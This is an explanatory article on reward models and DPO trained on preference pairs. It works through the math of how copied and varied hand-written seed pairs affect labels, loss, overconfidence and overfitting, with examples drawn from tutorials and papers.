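# Synthetic preference data made by duplicating and varying a few hand-written pairs, and the risks of training on it

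## Preference pairs and the reward models trained on them

A reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, higher for answers that people are more likely to prefer. Developers train it on comparisons, in which someone marks the better of two answers to the same prompt. The reward model is one part of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives the basic form of RLHF in three steps: train a language model that can follow questions, collect human comparisons and train a reward model on them, then adjust the language model so that its answers score well.

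Good comparisons take time and money to collect. People who write tutorials, demonstrations and small projects often have no comparison data, so they write a few pairs by hand and copy or reword them until the file has hundreds or thousands of rows. If someone writes ten comparisons and turns each into 100 rows, the training code will run on the resulting 1,000 rows without an error, and the training loss will go down. Whether the resulting scores are useful depends on how a reward model uses a comparison.

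### One preference pair

A preference pair is a prompt with two answers, one marked chosen (better) and one marked rejected (worse). A person writing pairs by hand might produce this one:

| Field | Text |
|---|---|
| Prompt | How do I boil an egg so that the yolk stays soft? |
| Chosen | Lower it into boiling water, leave it for six minutes, then cool it under cold water. |
| Rejected | Boil it until it is done. |

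Pairs from real projects have the same form. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians that shares its title with Lambert's book, take an example from PRISM, a public dataset of human feedback on answers from many language models. A user asked who the South African president was. The rejected answer was only the name Jacob Zuma, which was out of date. The chosen answer, from GPT-4, correctly named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that officeholders change and that the user should check a recent source. It was also much longer and more cautious than the rejected answer, and the label does not record which of these differences led the user to prefer it.

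As Lambert points out, the "chosen" answer is often just the better of the two shown, and both may be wrong. People also disagree about which answer is better. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) found that their labelers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. A mathematical description of preferences therefore has to allow for chance.

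### From two scores to a loss

Most reward models use the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives every item a hidden strength p, a positive number, and assumes that item i beats item j with probability p_i / (p_i + p_j). An answer three times as strong as its rival wins three times out of four. If we write each strength as e^r, where the score r can be any number, a line of algebra turns the formula into

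P(chosen beats rejected) = σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1.

Training looks for the scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. In practice the training code minimises the negative logarithm of the probability, which for one pair is

loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

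and for a dataset is the average of this quantity over all rows. Three score gaps show how it behaves (the logarithm is the natural one):

| Score gap, chosen minus rejected | Probability that chosen wins | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.693 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.127 |
| −2 | 0.12 | 2.127 |

At a gap of 0, the model gives each answer a 50% chance of being preferred, and its loss is 0.693, the same as if it had learned nothing about the pair. Ordering the answers wrongly by 2 points gives about seventeen times the loss of ordering them correctly by 2 points. The loss never reaches zero. It is about 0.007 at a gap of 5, and even when the model already orders a pair correctly, it can always lower the loss a little more by pushing the two scores further apart.

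The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so scores of 3 and 1 give the same loss as scores of 103 and 101. Adding a different constant for each prompt also leaves the loss unchanged, because each comparison is between two answers to the same prompt; *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) states this as a lemma. A score of 4 for an answer about eggs and a score of 1 for an answer about South Africa therefore do not show which answer is better. Developers sometimes fix the zero point by convention. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues shifted their reward model's outputs so that the human-written summaries in their dataset scored 0 on average.

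*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, recommends judging a reward model by how well it orders pairs outside its training data, whether its probabilities match observed frequencies, and what behavior it leads to. It advises against interpreting the raw score as an absolute amount of quality. It also describes the Bradley-Terry model as a convenient assumption about noisy choices, not a claim that human values are a single number.

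### How a language model becomes a reward model

A language model turns a text into lists of numbers, called hidden states, and its last layer converts these into a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). To make a reward model, developers replace that layer with a much smaller one, called a linear head. The head multiplies each number in the final hidden state by a weight and adds up the results to give one score for the whole text. The rest of the network is kept, so the reward model starts with what the language model had learned about language.

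In each training step, the model scores the prompt with the chosen answer and then with the rejected answer. The code computes the loss from the difference between the two scores, then slightly adjusts all the weights in the head, and usually those in the network underneath, to lower the loss. Lambert's example code computes the two scores and the loss in three lines.

Liu and colleagues describe the same thing in statistical terms. If the underlying network is held fixed, training the head is logistic regression, the standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome, on the difference between the two answers' hidden states. In LLaMA 7B, a mid-sized open model, that difference is a list of 4,096 numbers. Each pair provides information only about the direction in which its two answers differ. Ten pairs therefore cover at most ten directions, and the data don't determine the head's weights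 in the remaining directions.

An epoch is one pass of training over the whole dataset. Overfitting occurs when the model learns peculiarities of its training pairs that do not carry over to new ones, so training loss keeps falling while performance on new pairs stalls or gets worse. Held-out accuracy is how often the model scores the chosen answer above the rejected one on pairs kept out of training. Random guessing gives 50%.

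Because people disagree, held-out accuracy on open-ended questions usually stays well short of 100%. Stiennon and colleagues' 6.7-billion-parameter reward model, trained on all their data, was only beginning to approach the accuracy of a single human judge. Reward models overfit quickly, so developers commonly train them for only one epoch. Rows that share a prompt can also cause overfitting. Ouyang and colleagues had labelers rank four to nine answers to each prompt, which yields 6 to 36 pairs, and kept all the pairs from one prompt in the same training batch. They cited computational efficiency, but Lambert notes that the model may otherwise overfit to the prompts.

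### What the scores are for

The policy is the language model that developers want to improve. It generates answers to a large set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. A penalty keeps the policy from drifting too far from its starting point, because the reward model was trained on only a narrow range of answers and its scores become unreliable outside that range. Stiennon and colleagues measured the effect of weakening this penalty. Light optimization produced summaries that people liked better, but further optimization made them worse, and eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human preferences.

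Direct preference optimization (DPO), introduced by Rafailov and colleagues, applies the same kind of loss directly to the policy, without a separate reward model. It replaces each score r with β · log(π(answer) / π_ref(answer)), where π is the probability that the policy gives the answer, π_ref is the probability under the starting model, and β is a constant that sets how strongly training keeps the policy close to the starting model. Running DPO on the 1,000 rows therefore still fits a reward to ten comparisons, but leaves no separate reward model whose scores could be inspected.

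### How many comparisons real projects collect

Early projects trained reward models on tens of thousands of examples. Stiennon and colleagues, at OpenAI, collected 64,832 comparisons between summaries, mostly of Reddit posts, and reported that the training set took thousands of hours of labelers' time. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) reports that the reward model for WebGPT, an OpenAI system that answered questions by searching the web, was trained on about 16,000 pairs. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues used rankings by about 40 contractors on 33,000 prompts. Meta's Llama 2, in 2023, used 2.9 million examples, and its reward model was still improving at that size.

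Recent human-judged datasets run from a few thousand comparisons to a few hundred thousand. NVIDIA's *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) contains 40,476 pairs. Three to five people judged each pair, giving at least 120,000 judgments from more than 6,400 annotators. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) describes a Meta dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators in five countries. *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026) has 6,858 comparisons on a single task, choosing the better of two AI-built websites.

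Much larger preference datasets now tend to rely on language models for the labels, the answers or both. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) trained on 26 million pairs, most of which models had labeled or filtered with guidance from a smaller human-checked set. *PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) used language models to write roughly 500,000 pairs from the survey answers of 2,000 people. Working reward models can also be trained on a mix of human-annotated and generated pairs, as in *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), which used 82,000 pairs.

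The number of rows in a preference dataset is a poor guide to its value. Stiennon and colleagues found that doubling their training data, even with new comparisons rather than copies, raised held-out accuracy by only about 1.1 percentage points. Shen and colleagues found that a reward model trained on 10,000 examples from one dataset scored higher on RewardBench, a public benchmark, than one trained on 140,000 examples from another.

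A learner or a small team can't easily collect even the smaller of these sets. Zhang and colleagues paid their annotators between $28 and $90 an hour. Companies that supply such data work on contracts. Lambert puts a smaller contract at around $500,000, delivered over about six weeks, and a good part of the early batches will probably be discarded. Suppliers also tend to serve large or famous customers before newcomers. Lambert writes that many new teams use no human data and rely instead on feedback from AI models or on reward models that someone else has trained.

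They could also download a public dataset such as HelpSteer3-Preference, which is free and licensed for commercial use. But its prompts came from other people and its answers from other models, and comparisons are thought to work best when the answers come from the model being trained, or at least from a closely related one. A team with an unusual subject may find no suitable dataset, and a teacher may want an example short enough to read in full. Either could write ten pairs in perhaps an hour.

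## How a few hand-written pairs become a thousand rows

Ten pairs are too few to test a training program properly. *Lab Specification*, a handout from an online course on fine-tuning language models, uses 16 pairs in each training step and schedules an evaluation every 50 steps, so ten pairs would not fill even one step. With 1,000 rows, 100 of them held back for testing, one epoch takes about 56 steps, which is enough to show how the loss changes and to run one evaluation.

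The ten hand-written pairs are the seed pairs, or seeds. A row identical to its seed is a copy, and a row with changed wording but the same label is a variant. Nobody reads a variant and decides afresh which answer is better. It keeps the label of its seed, and such a label is an inherited label. The whole procedure fits in ten lines of pseudocode:

```
seeds = [(prompt, chosen, rejected), ...]    # ten pairs, written by hand
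rows = []
for seed in seeds:
    for i in 1 to 100:
        vary = random_choice(variations)     # "change nothing" is one of them
        rows.append(vary(seed))              # chosen stays chosen
shuffle(rows)
train_rows, test_rows = rows[1 to 900], rows[901 to 1000]
model = train_reward_model(train_rows)
print(accuracy(model, test_rows))
```

If "change nothing" is the only variation, the result is 100 exact copies of each seed. The loop produces the rows seed by seed, so without shuffling the model would see 100 rows about eggs, then 100 about the next question. The last 100 rows, which are used for the test, would all come from the tenth seed, so the test would at least use a question the model had not seen. Shuffling puts rows from practically every seed in both the training and test sets, which makes the accuracy in the last line hard to interpret.

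The code in *Lab Specification* takes nearly the same steps if a ready-made dataset fails to load or has fewer than 200 rows. It repeats a list of prompts 20 times, builds one row from each, keeps the first 500 rows and holds back a random 10% for evaluation. The handout includes ten of the prompts, and according to it the full script has more than 50. With exactly 50, each prompt would appear ten times in the 500 rows. All the answers come from two templates. The chosen one introduces a direct, concise answer, and the rejected one begins "Well, that's an interesting question". Both have only a placeholder in square brackets where the substance of the answer should be.

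Some tutorials repeat the pairs during training instead of duplicating them in the file. *RLHF*, a lesson from another programming course, has six hand-written pairs, which it calls synthetic preference data. The code trains on them for ten epochs and then measures accuracy on the same six.

### One seed and four variants

Suppose one of the ten seeds asks for the capital of France. The table shows that seed and four variants, each made in a different way.

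| | Prompt | Chosen | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | What is the capital of France? | The capital is Paris. | It is the city where the government sits. |
| New country | What is the capital of Italy? | The capital is Rome. | It is the city where the government sits. |
| Opening phrase | What is the capital of France? | Good question! The capital is Paris. | Good question! It is the city where the government sits. |
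| Typos | Waht is the captial of France? | The capital is Paris. | It is the city where the government sits. |
| Paraphrase | Which city is France's capital? | Paris is the French capital. | The one where the French government has its seat. |

The inherited label is right in all four variants, because the chosen answer still names the city and the rejected answer still avoids naming it. A program that makes 99 such rows from every seed will sometimes make the inherited label wrong, and how this happens depends on the kind of variation.

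### What each variation changes, and when the label fails

Plain copying leaves a pair unchanged, so the label on a copy is exactly as good as the label on its seed. If one of the ten seeds has the wrong label, 100 of the thousand rows will too. InstructGPT's labelers agreed with each other 73% of the time. At that rate, a second person would disagree with the labels on two or three of the ten seeds, and therefore on 200 or 300 rows. Hand-written pairs probably cause less disagreement, since their author usually makes the rejected answer clearly bad.

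To fill slots, the author turns a seed into a template, such as "What is the capital of [country]?", and a program inserts countries from a list. If only the prompt has a slot, the row for Australia still has "The capital is Paris" as its chosen answer, which is false. The rejected answer, "It is the city where the government sits," is vague but true of Canberra. Anyone who read the row would reverse the label or delete the row.

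A second slot in the chosen answer solves this if someone supplies a table of countries and capitals. Some countries will still not fit. The Dutch government sits in The Hague while the capital is Amsterdam, so in that row the rejected answer is false as well as vague. The label is still correct, but the answers no longer differ in the way the author intended. South Africa has three capitals, so a chosen answer that names one of them is incomplete.

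Substitution can also create the preference itself. *DPO in practice*, a video lesson from DeepLearning.AI, trains a small model called Qwen to introduce itself as "Deep Qwen". The code takes about 1,000 prompts about the model's identity and has the model answer them. Each answer goes into the rejected column, and the same answer with "Qwen" replaced by "Deep Qwen" goes into the chosen column. For this narrow purpose, the label is right by construction. But if the model answers a prompt without giving its name, the replacement changes nothing and the two columns hold the same text. The score gap for that row is then always 0, its loss stays at 0.693, and the model learns nothing from it.

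Synonym swapping replaces single words and keeps the sentence structure. It fails when the program ignores context. For example, a thesaurus lists "funds" under "capital", but neither answer addresses the question "What is the funds of France?" In the egg pair, a program might replace "leave it for six minutes" with "abandon it for six minutes", which is only odd. It might also replace "soft" with "quiet", which makes both the prompt and its label meaningless.

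Adding an opening or closing phrase, such as "Good question!" or "I hope this helps!", doesn't change the content of either answer. If both answers get the phrase, the label usually stays correct. An exception is a seed pair whose chosen answer was preferred because it followed an instruction to reply in one word, since neither answer follows that instruction once the phrase is added. If only the chosen answers get the phrase, it becomes a shortcut feature, a surface property that predicts the label without being the reason for it.

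Shared opening phrases can also end up in the wrong column. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, the manual for a widely used training library, describes a function for files that have no separate prompt column. The function takes the longest opening text that the chosen and rejected entries share and treats it as the prompt. In plain-text data, a "Good question!" that opens both answers would therefore become part of the prompt. This doesn't change the DPO loss, because the shared opening contributes equally to both scores and cancels. But anyone who later generates answers to those prompts will be using prompts that already contain the start of an answer.

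Typos leave words recognizable and usually don't affect the label, and in a prompt they resemble what real users type. They are riskier in an answer, where a program that swaps neighbouring characters can turn 1945 into 1954 and make a correct date false. In the format that PyTorch's *Preference datasets* describes, the chosen and rejected entries each contain the whole conversation, and the prompt must be identical in both, so any typo in the prompt has to appear in both entries. If the program misspells the prompt only in the rejected entry, the model can learn to tell the answers apart by the spelling of the question.

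Paraphrasing with a language model changes the text the most. Wording, sentence structure and length can all differ from the seed, and only the meaning should stay the same. But a model trained to be helpful may change the meaning too. When told to reword "Boil it until it is done.", it might add a cooking time, making the rejected answer about as good as the chosen one. It might also shorten "leave it for six minutes" to "leave it for a few minutes", which removes what made the chosen answer better. These failures are hard to find because they follow no rule. Reading 990 paraphrases at half a minute each takes more than eight hours, and a person who reads every row could judge each one afresh, in which case the labels would no longer be inherited from the seeds.

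*Lab Specification* recommends a quicker check, which is to read five random pairs and try to explain why each chosen answer is better. A sample of five will usually expose a common fault but miss a rare one. If half the rows have a wrong label, the sample will include at least one of them 97% of the time, but if 2% do, it will include one only about 10% of the time. The check also depends on how carefully the reader looks, because in the handout's own fallback data the difference between the answers is easy to explain even though both lack any content.

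A rule can also label rows whose text doesn't come from a seed. *Train a reward model for RLHF*, a tutorial from the data-labeling software maker Argilla, has 7,401 prompts, each with one answer by a person and one by a language model, Falcon-7B-instruct. The tutorial supplies a labeled version for readers who haven't labeled the data themselves, and the code in its appendix marks the human answer as better in every row. This rule is plausible on average but surely wrong for some rows. For example, when a user wanted to know how to accept change, the human answer was "Embrace the change and see the difference".

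### Swapping the order of the two answers

Reversing the order of the answers in each pair, and changing the label to match, doubles the number of rows in a dataset. For a reward model of the kind described so far, the new rows add nothing that exact copies would not.

Suppose that each row lists a first and a second answer, with a label y that is 1 if the first is better and 0 if the second is. The Bradley-Terry loss for the row is

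loss = −y · log σ(r_first − r_second) − (1 − y) · log σ(r_second − r_first)

Here A is the better answer and B is the other. When A comes first, y is 1, the second term vanishes, and the loss is −log σ(r_A − r_B). When B comes first, y is 0, the first term vanishes, and the loss is again −log σ(r_A − r_B). The two rows give the same loss for every setting of the model's weights, so they also have the same gradient, which is the direction and size of the adjustment that training makes.

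This works because the model scores each answer separately, as in the training loop on ApX Machine Learning, a tutorial site. A's score depends only on the prompt and A, not on B or on which answer came first in the file. Lambert also gives the loss in an equivalent form, log(1 + e^(r_rejected − r_chosen)), which likewise contains only the two scores.

Most training files have no order to swap anyway, because they store the answers in columns named "chosen" and "rejected". Exchanging the contents of those columns reverses the preference. If a program does this by mistake to half the copies of a pair, and d is the score gap r_A − r_B, the average loss on those copies is

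½ · [−log σ(d) − log σ(−d)]

which is smallest at d = 0, where it equals 0.693. Training then pushes the two scores together, and the model ends up treating the answers as equally good.

Order matters for a judge that reads both answers together, usually a language model that receives the prompt and both answers in a single text and replies "A" or "B". Such a judge may change its pick when the answers are swapped. If the better answer comes first in every training row, the judge can get every row right by always replying "A", without comparing the answers. If the order is swapped in half the rows, that strategy is right only half the time. The swapped rows therefore teach the judge to ignore position, although they contain no new evidence about what people prefer.

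The order of answers can mislead people too. Argilla recommends showing answers from two models in random order, because labelers may otherwise notice a pattern and start to favor one model. The tutorial's main example always puts the human-written answer first, but the code in its appendix randomizes the order.

### What a toy dataset is good for

A dataset of copies and variants is a reasonable way to test a training program before real data arrives. The easiest thing to test is the file format, since ten rows are enough to find out in a minute whether a trainer accepts a file. Hugging Face illustrates the format for preference data with a single row, in which the prompt is "The sky is", the chosen answer is "blue" and the rejected answer is "green". In a forum thread titled *ORPO/DPO dataset clarification*, a user could not tell whether the prompt should have its own column, as in the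 documentation, or be repeated inside both answer columns, as in a published dataset.

Copied rows can also test whether training fits in memory. DPO keeps two models in memory, the policy and a frozen copy of its starting point. *Lab Specification* stores the policy in compressed form so that a model with 3 to 4 billion parameters fits on a graphics card with 24 gigabytes. The memory needed for training depends on the size of the model, the number of pairs the card handles at once and the length of the texts. It doesn't depend on whether the rows differ, so copies work as well as real data for this test if they are as long as the real data will be. The rows about France are too short, with fewer than 25 words each, while the handout's settings allow 1,024 tokens.

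The loss gives a third check. When DPO starts, the policy and the frozen copy are identical, so every score is 0 and the loss should be about 0.693, as *Preference data and DPO*, a short online lesson, points out. A very different value means the setup is wrong. The loss on a few repeated pairs should then fall quickly. If it stays where it started, the program may not be updating the weights, the two columns may contain the same text, or half the labels may be reversed.

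This check can catch mistakes that produce no error message, such as one in the training code in *RLHF*. The gradient for a linear head depends on the difference between the hidden states of the two answers, but the lesson's code uses only the preferred answer and skips the transformer layers when it computes the representation. Each step therefore tends to raise the preferred answer's score and does nothing specific to lower the other one. Since the same weights score both answers, the two scores may rise together. The program still runs to the end, and the only symptom would be a loss that hardly falls on six pairs that any working reward model could memorize.

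A toy dataset allows a stricter test if its author knows what the model ought to learn. Oakland University's *Reward Model Training Demo* generates its labels from a hidden rule that gives correctness and safety more weight than length. The reward model is a short list of weights, so the student can watch during training whether they come to reflect the rule. With ten hand-written pairs, there is usually no rule to compare against because the author picked the better answers by feel.

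Teaching materials mostly present their small datasets as stand-ins. ApX Machine Learning's *Hands on core RLHF components* includes one sample pair, with a comment that the reader should replace it with a real dataset. *Preference data and DPO* accompanies an app that lets users start training once they have judged four pairs. It describes four pairs as "enough to see the machinery work, not enough to define a broad preference".

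The DeepLearning.AI lesson trains a very small model on 100 of its 1,000 rows so that the exercise can run without a graphics card, then shows results from a larger model trained on all of them. Learners don't always notice this difference. In a thread called *DPO performed on the provided code-lab leads to gibberish result*, a student who had run the small version asked why the model produced nonsense about its identity. Someone replied that this was expected from a model with 135 million parameters trained on so few samples.

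### Starting from prompts instead of pairs

Current tools for producing synthetic preference data often need far less input from a person. NVIDIA's *Generate Preference Data for DPO* describes a program that starts with only prompts. For each prompt, a language model writes two answers, one at a temperature of 0.9 and one at 0.3 (temperature controls the randomness in word choice). In a third call, the same model decides which answer is more helpful and correct. The program then puts the better answer in the chosen column and the other in the rejected column. A dataset of 500 rows takes 1,500 calls, and NVIDIA suggests generating two rows first to check whether the model returns usable verdicts.

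A prompt about Australia would therefore get its own two answers, and the label would come from comparing them. No label is inherited, so the mistake with Paris can't occur in the same form. The quality of the labels depends on the judge, which in NVIDIA's example is the same model that wrote the answers. The judge also gets the high-temperature answer first in every row. If it favors the first answer, it will choose high-temperature answers more often, whether or not they are better. Randomizing the order would be an easy fix.

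Lambert lists other uses of language models in current training pipelines, including writing new prompts from seed examples, modifying existing prompts and filtering out poor answers. Whoever wrote the ten pairs could discard the hand-written answers and feed the ten prompts into such a pipeline. A hundred rows per prompt would still cover only ten questions, but each row could contain two answers that appear nowhere else in the file and a judgment of which is better.

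## What exact copies do to the training loss

Copying every seed pair the same number of times does not change which scores fit the data best, but it makes the model train on each pair more often. Because the loss keeps falling as the gap between the two responses' scores widens, the extra training can make the model nearly certain of a preference that rests on a single judgment.

### Copying every pair equally often

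Let ℓ₁ be the loss on the first seed pair, ℓ₂ the loss on the second, and so on. The average loss over the ten seeds is

(ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓ₁₀) / 10

and with 100 copies of each it is

(100ℓ₁ + 100ℓ₂ + … + 100ℓ₁₀) / 1,000

Copying every pair 100 times multiplies both the total loss and the number of rows by 100, so the average loss stays the same whatever the model's weights are. The original and copied files therefore have the same gradient and the same minimum. A program that computed the gradient over the whole file before each step would produce the same model from either file in the same number of steps. Most programs use small batches instead. A random batch of 16 of the 1,000 rows contains about eight different pairs, so single steps are noisier, but on average they follow the same direction as the full gradient.

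Some programs add up the losses without dividing by the number of rows. With plain gradient descent, 100 copies then have the same effect as a learning rate 100 times as high. They also weaken any L2 penalty, an extra term (λ/2)·‖w‖² that grows with the squares of the weights w and so keeps them small. With k copies of each pair, the total is

k·(ℓ₁ + … + ℓ₁₀) + (λ/2)·‖w‖² = k · [ (ℓ₁ + … + ℓ₁₀) + (λ/2k)·‖w‖² ]

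The factor k in front of the bracket doesn't move the minimum, so training on k copies has the same minimum as training on the uncopied pairs with a penalty 1/k as strong. In the smallest possible case, with one pair and a model whose single weight w is the score gap itself, the minimum is where k / (1 + e^w) = λw. With λ = 1, one row gives a gap of 0.40, or 60% confidence in the chosen answer, while a hundred copies give a gap of 3.36, or 97% confidence. Lambert's example code takes the mean over pairs, and copying would not weaken a penalty added to that mean.

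### One epoch of rows, a hundred epochs of pairs

One epoch over the 1,000 rows trains the model on each of the ten pairs 100 times, or about 90 times if a tenth of the rows are held back for testing. The training log records one epoch but doesn't show how few different pairs the file contains. Lambert calls a single epoch the most common practice for reward models, and someone who trains on the copied file departs from that practice without noticing.

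Ouyang and colleagues saw overfitting with far less repetition. When they shuffled all the comparisons from their labelers' rankings into one dataset, the reward model overfit in a single pass. No comparison occurred twice, but each answer in a ranking of K answers appears in K − 1 comparisons, so training could use the same answer three to eight times. Their footnote explains that the model tends to overfit after one epoch, and that repeating data within an epoch has the same effect. Putting all comparisons from one prompt into a single batch stopped the overfitting and much improved the results on held-out data. In the running example, training uses each answer 100 times, always in the same comparison.

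Their solution would work for copies too. If all 100 copies of a pair were in one batch and the program averaged their losses, the epoch would have ten steps, one for each seed. The copies would then only add computing time.

Training for one epoch is a rule of thumb, but some good reward models are trained for longer. *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports that, in a large set of newly trained reward models, eight of the best 18 had trained for two epochs. Extra epochs did not in themselves make the models less useful for training a policy. *A Long Way to Go* (2023) describes training until accuracy on held-out pairs stopped rising, which usually took one or two epochs. In a separate run of five epochs, that accuracy did not fall much.

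These results are about accuracy, which depends only on the order of the two scores. The loss also depends on the size of the gap between them, so it can get worse while accuracy stays the same, as the model becomes more confident about the pairs it gets wrong. The experiments also used far more data. The training sets in *A Long Way to Go* had 18,000 to 100,000 examples, and five passes over those are very different from 100 passes over ten.

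Removing the copies doesn't make the rule usable either. An epoch over ten pairs would be a single step, and at normal learning rates the model would learn almost nothing from it. The loss on ten pairs will only fall visibly if they are repeated. It is useful to know how many times each pair is repeated, and the epoch setting gives that number only if the file has no copies.

### How far one judgment can push the scores

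The growth of the gap can be worked out exactly for one pair and one weight. Let w be the score gap, starting at 0. The loss is log(1 + e^(−w)), and its slope is −1 / (1 + e^w). Gradient descent moves w against the slope. If the steps are small enough to treat as continuous motion, then

dw/dt = 1 / (1 + e^w)

where t is the learning rate times the number of steps. Multiplying both sides by (1 + e^w) and integrating from w = 0 at t = 0 gives

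w + e^w = t + 1

For large t, the gap is close to the logarithm of t. It grows ever more slowly but never stops.

| Training time t | Score gap w | Confidence in the chosen answer | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 0.693 |
| 1 | 0.44 | 61% | 0.496 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 90% | 0.107 |
| 100 | 4.57 | 99% | 0.010 |
| 1,000 | 6.90 | 99.9% | 0.001 |

At a learning rate of 0.1, one step on one row moves the gap from 0 to 0.05 and the confidence from 50% to 51%. A hundred steps, one for each copy, raise the confidence to about 90%, although the only evidence is still that one person preferred one answer once.

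If the agreement rate among InstructGPT's labelers applied to this pair, the right confidence would be 73%, which corresponds to a gap of about 1. The gap reaches that value at t = 2.7 and keeps growing. A falling training loss doesn't reveal this overconfidence, because the loss only measures how well the scores fit the recorded label.

Real networks and optimizers change how fast the gap grows, but they don't set a limit on it. With a linear head, the growth rate is also proportional to the squared length of the difference between the two answers' hidden states. In a model like LLaMA 7B, where hidden states have 4,096 dimensions, these differences are almost certainly linearly independent for ten pairs. The head can then match all ten labels, even if they were assigned at random. Once every pair is in the right order, doubling all the head's weights doubles every gap and lowers every loss,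 so no finite set of weights gives the lowest loss. Training ends when the schedule runs out or a penalty on the weights balances the push toward larger ones, and copies make the schedule longer.

In DPO, even a modest score gap can require a very large change in probabilities, because the score is β times a log ratio of probabilities. With β = 0.1, a common setting, a gap of 6.9 requires the odds of the chosen answer against the rejected one to grow by a factor of e^69, or about 10^30. The policy usually does this by making the rejected answer extremely improbable.

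### When some pairs have more copies than others

A file often ends up with unequal numbers of copies. A filter may delete more rows from one seed than from another, or the author may repeat a favorite pair to give it more influence. In total, k copies of a pair contribute the same loss as one copy with a weight of k.

Suppose that in one seed pair the chosen answer cites a source and the rejected one doesn't, while in a second pair it is the other way round. If the model has only one weight w, for whether an answer cites a source, the two pairs contradict each other. With k copies of the first pair and one of the second, the summed loss is

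k · log(1 + e^(−w)) + log(1 + e^w)

The slope of the loss is zero where e^w = k, so the best weight is w = ln k. At that weight, the model assigns the answer with a source a probability of k / (k + 1). This is 50% with one copy of each pair, 90% with nine copies of the first pair, and 99% with 99 copies. Copying alone raises the probability from 50% to 99%, without anyone making a new judgment.

Rankings cause the same problem in real datasets. Lambert points out that without a correction, prompts with more ranked answers would count for more. A prompt with nine answers would weigh six times as much as one with four. Ouyang and colleagues divided each prompt's loss by its number of comparisons. The equivalent for a file of copies is to divide each row's loss by the number of rows from its seed.

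Weights have a weaker effect when the pairs don't contradict each other. Suppose the two pairs concern different features, with separate weights w₁ and w₂, and the first pair has 99 copies. Then w₁ grows as if its clock ran 99 times as fast:

w₁ + e^(w₁) = 99t + 1 and w₂ + e^(w₂) = t + 1

At t = 10, the gaps are 6.9 and 2.2, a ratio of about 3. At t = 1,000, they are 11.5 and 6.9, a ratio of 1.7. The first gap stays larger by roughly ln 99, or 4.6, but this difference matters less and less as both gaps grow. The model also ranks both pairs correctly from the first step, so an accuracy test would show no difference.

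Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, observed this in neural networks. They trained networks to tell photographs of cats from photographs of dogs, and weighted the loss on one class more heavily than the other, by up to 256 to 1. Early in training, the networks favored the class with the larger weight. After 1,000 epochs, the share of test images that they classified as dogs no longer depended on the loss weights. An L2 penalty restored part of the effect, because it stops the network's parameters from growing without limit. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, did not. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, later gave a theoretical account of why the loss weights lose their influence.

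Byrd and Lipton also ran an experiment in which they flipped 5% of the labels, so that the true classes overlapped. The weights still made little difference, since the network could memorize the flipped examples one by one. In another experiment, they removed examples from one class instead of lowering its weight, and this did have a lasting effect. They suggest that the final model may depend only on where the training examples lie and not on their density, which is all that exact copies change.

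A large reward model can usually satisfy both pairs about sources, because the prompts and the rest of the answers also differ. The tie at ln k then applies only to the weight that the two pairs share. The exception is a file that contains the same pair with both labels, for instance because two people disagreed about it. No model can rank the same two answers both ways, so the number of copies with each label permanently determines the result.

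Even without contradictions, unequal copying probably matters in the running example, because training ends before its effect fades. When Byrd and Lipton fine-tuned BERT, a pretrained language model, to recognize paraphrases, the models with the most extreme weights took over 100 epochs to settle, while BERT users typically train for three or four. The ten pairs in the running example get about 100 passes, usually with a learning rate that shrinks towards the end.

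### One comparison against a thousand

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024), in *Iterative Data Smoothing*, used a small example to explain why reward models overfit. Three options have true rewards of 1, 0 and 0. People compare the first with the second 1,000 times and the first with the third only once. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the first option wins each comparison with probability 0.73.

In the thousand comparisons, the first option wins about 731 times and loses about 269 times. The best-fitting gap is ln(731/269), almost exactly the true value of 1. The 269 or so losses keep the gap finite, because each would add heavily to the training loss of a model that was certain of the first option. The single comparison has no opposing result to limit the gap, so the best fit is plus infinity if the first option wins and minus infinity if it loses, which happens with probability 0.27. If it loses,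 the third option gets the highest score, and a policy trained without a limit on how far it may move settles on an option with a true reward of 0.

A pair with 1,000 copies fills as many rows as the well-measured pair, but it behaves like a pair compared only once. All its rows record the same outcome, so nothing in them limits how large the gap can grow. In the running example, each of the ten pairs rests on a single comparison.

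Zhu and colleagues also give a reason why stopping early works. They prove that if all scores start equal, then after one step of gradient descent the difference between two options' scores is proportional to the difference between their net wins (wins minus losses). In their example, the first option has about 462 net wins from the thousand comparisons. If it loses the single comparison with the third option, it has about 461 and the third option has 1, so the first option still scores far higher after one step.

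Copies remove this protection. Suppose someone copies the unlucky comparison until it also fills 1,000 rows. The third option now has 1,000 net wins, and the first has 462 − 1,000 = −538. The wrong option leads after the first step, so stopping early can't help.

Their remedy, iterative data smoothing, changes the labels during training. Each pair starts with a label y of 1 for the recorded winner. After each epoch, the program mixes the label with the model's own prediction:

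new y = (1 − β) · old y + β · σ(score gap)

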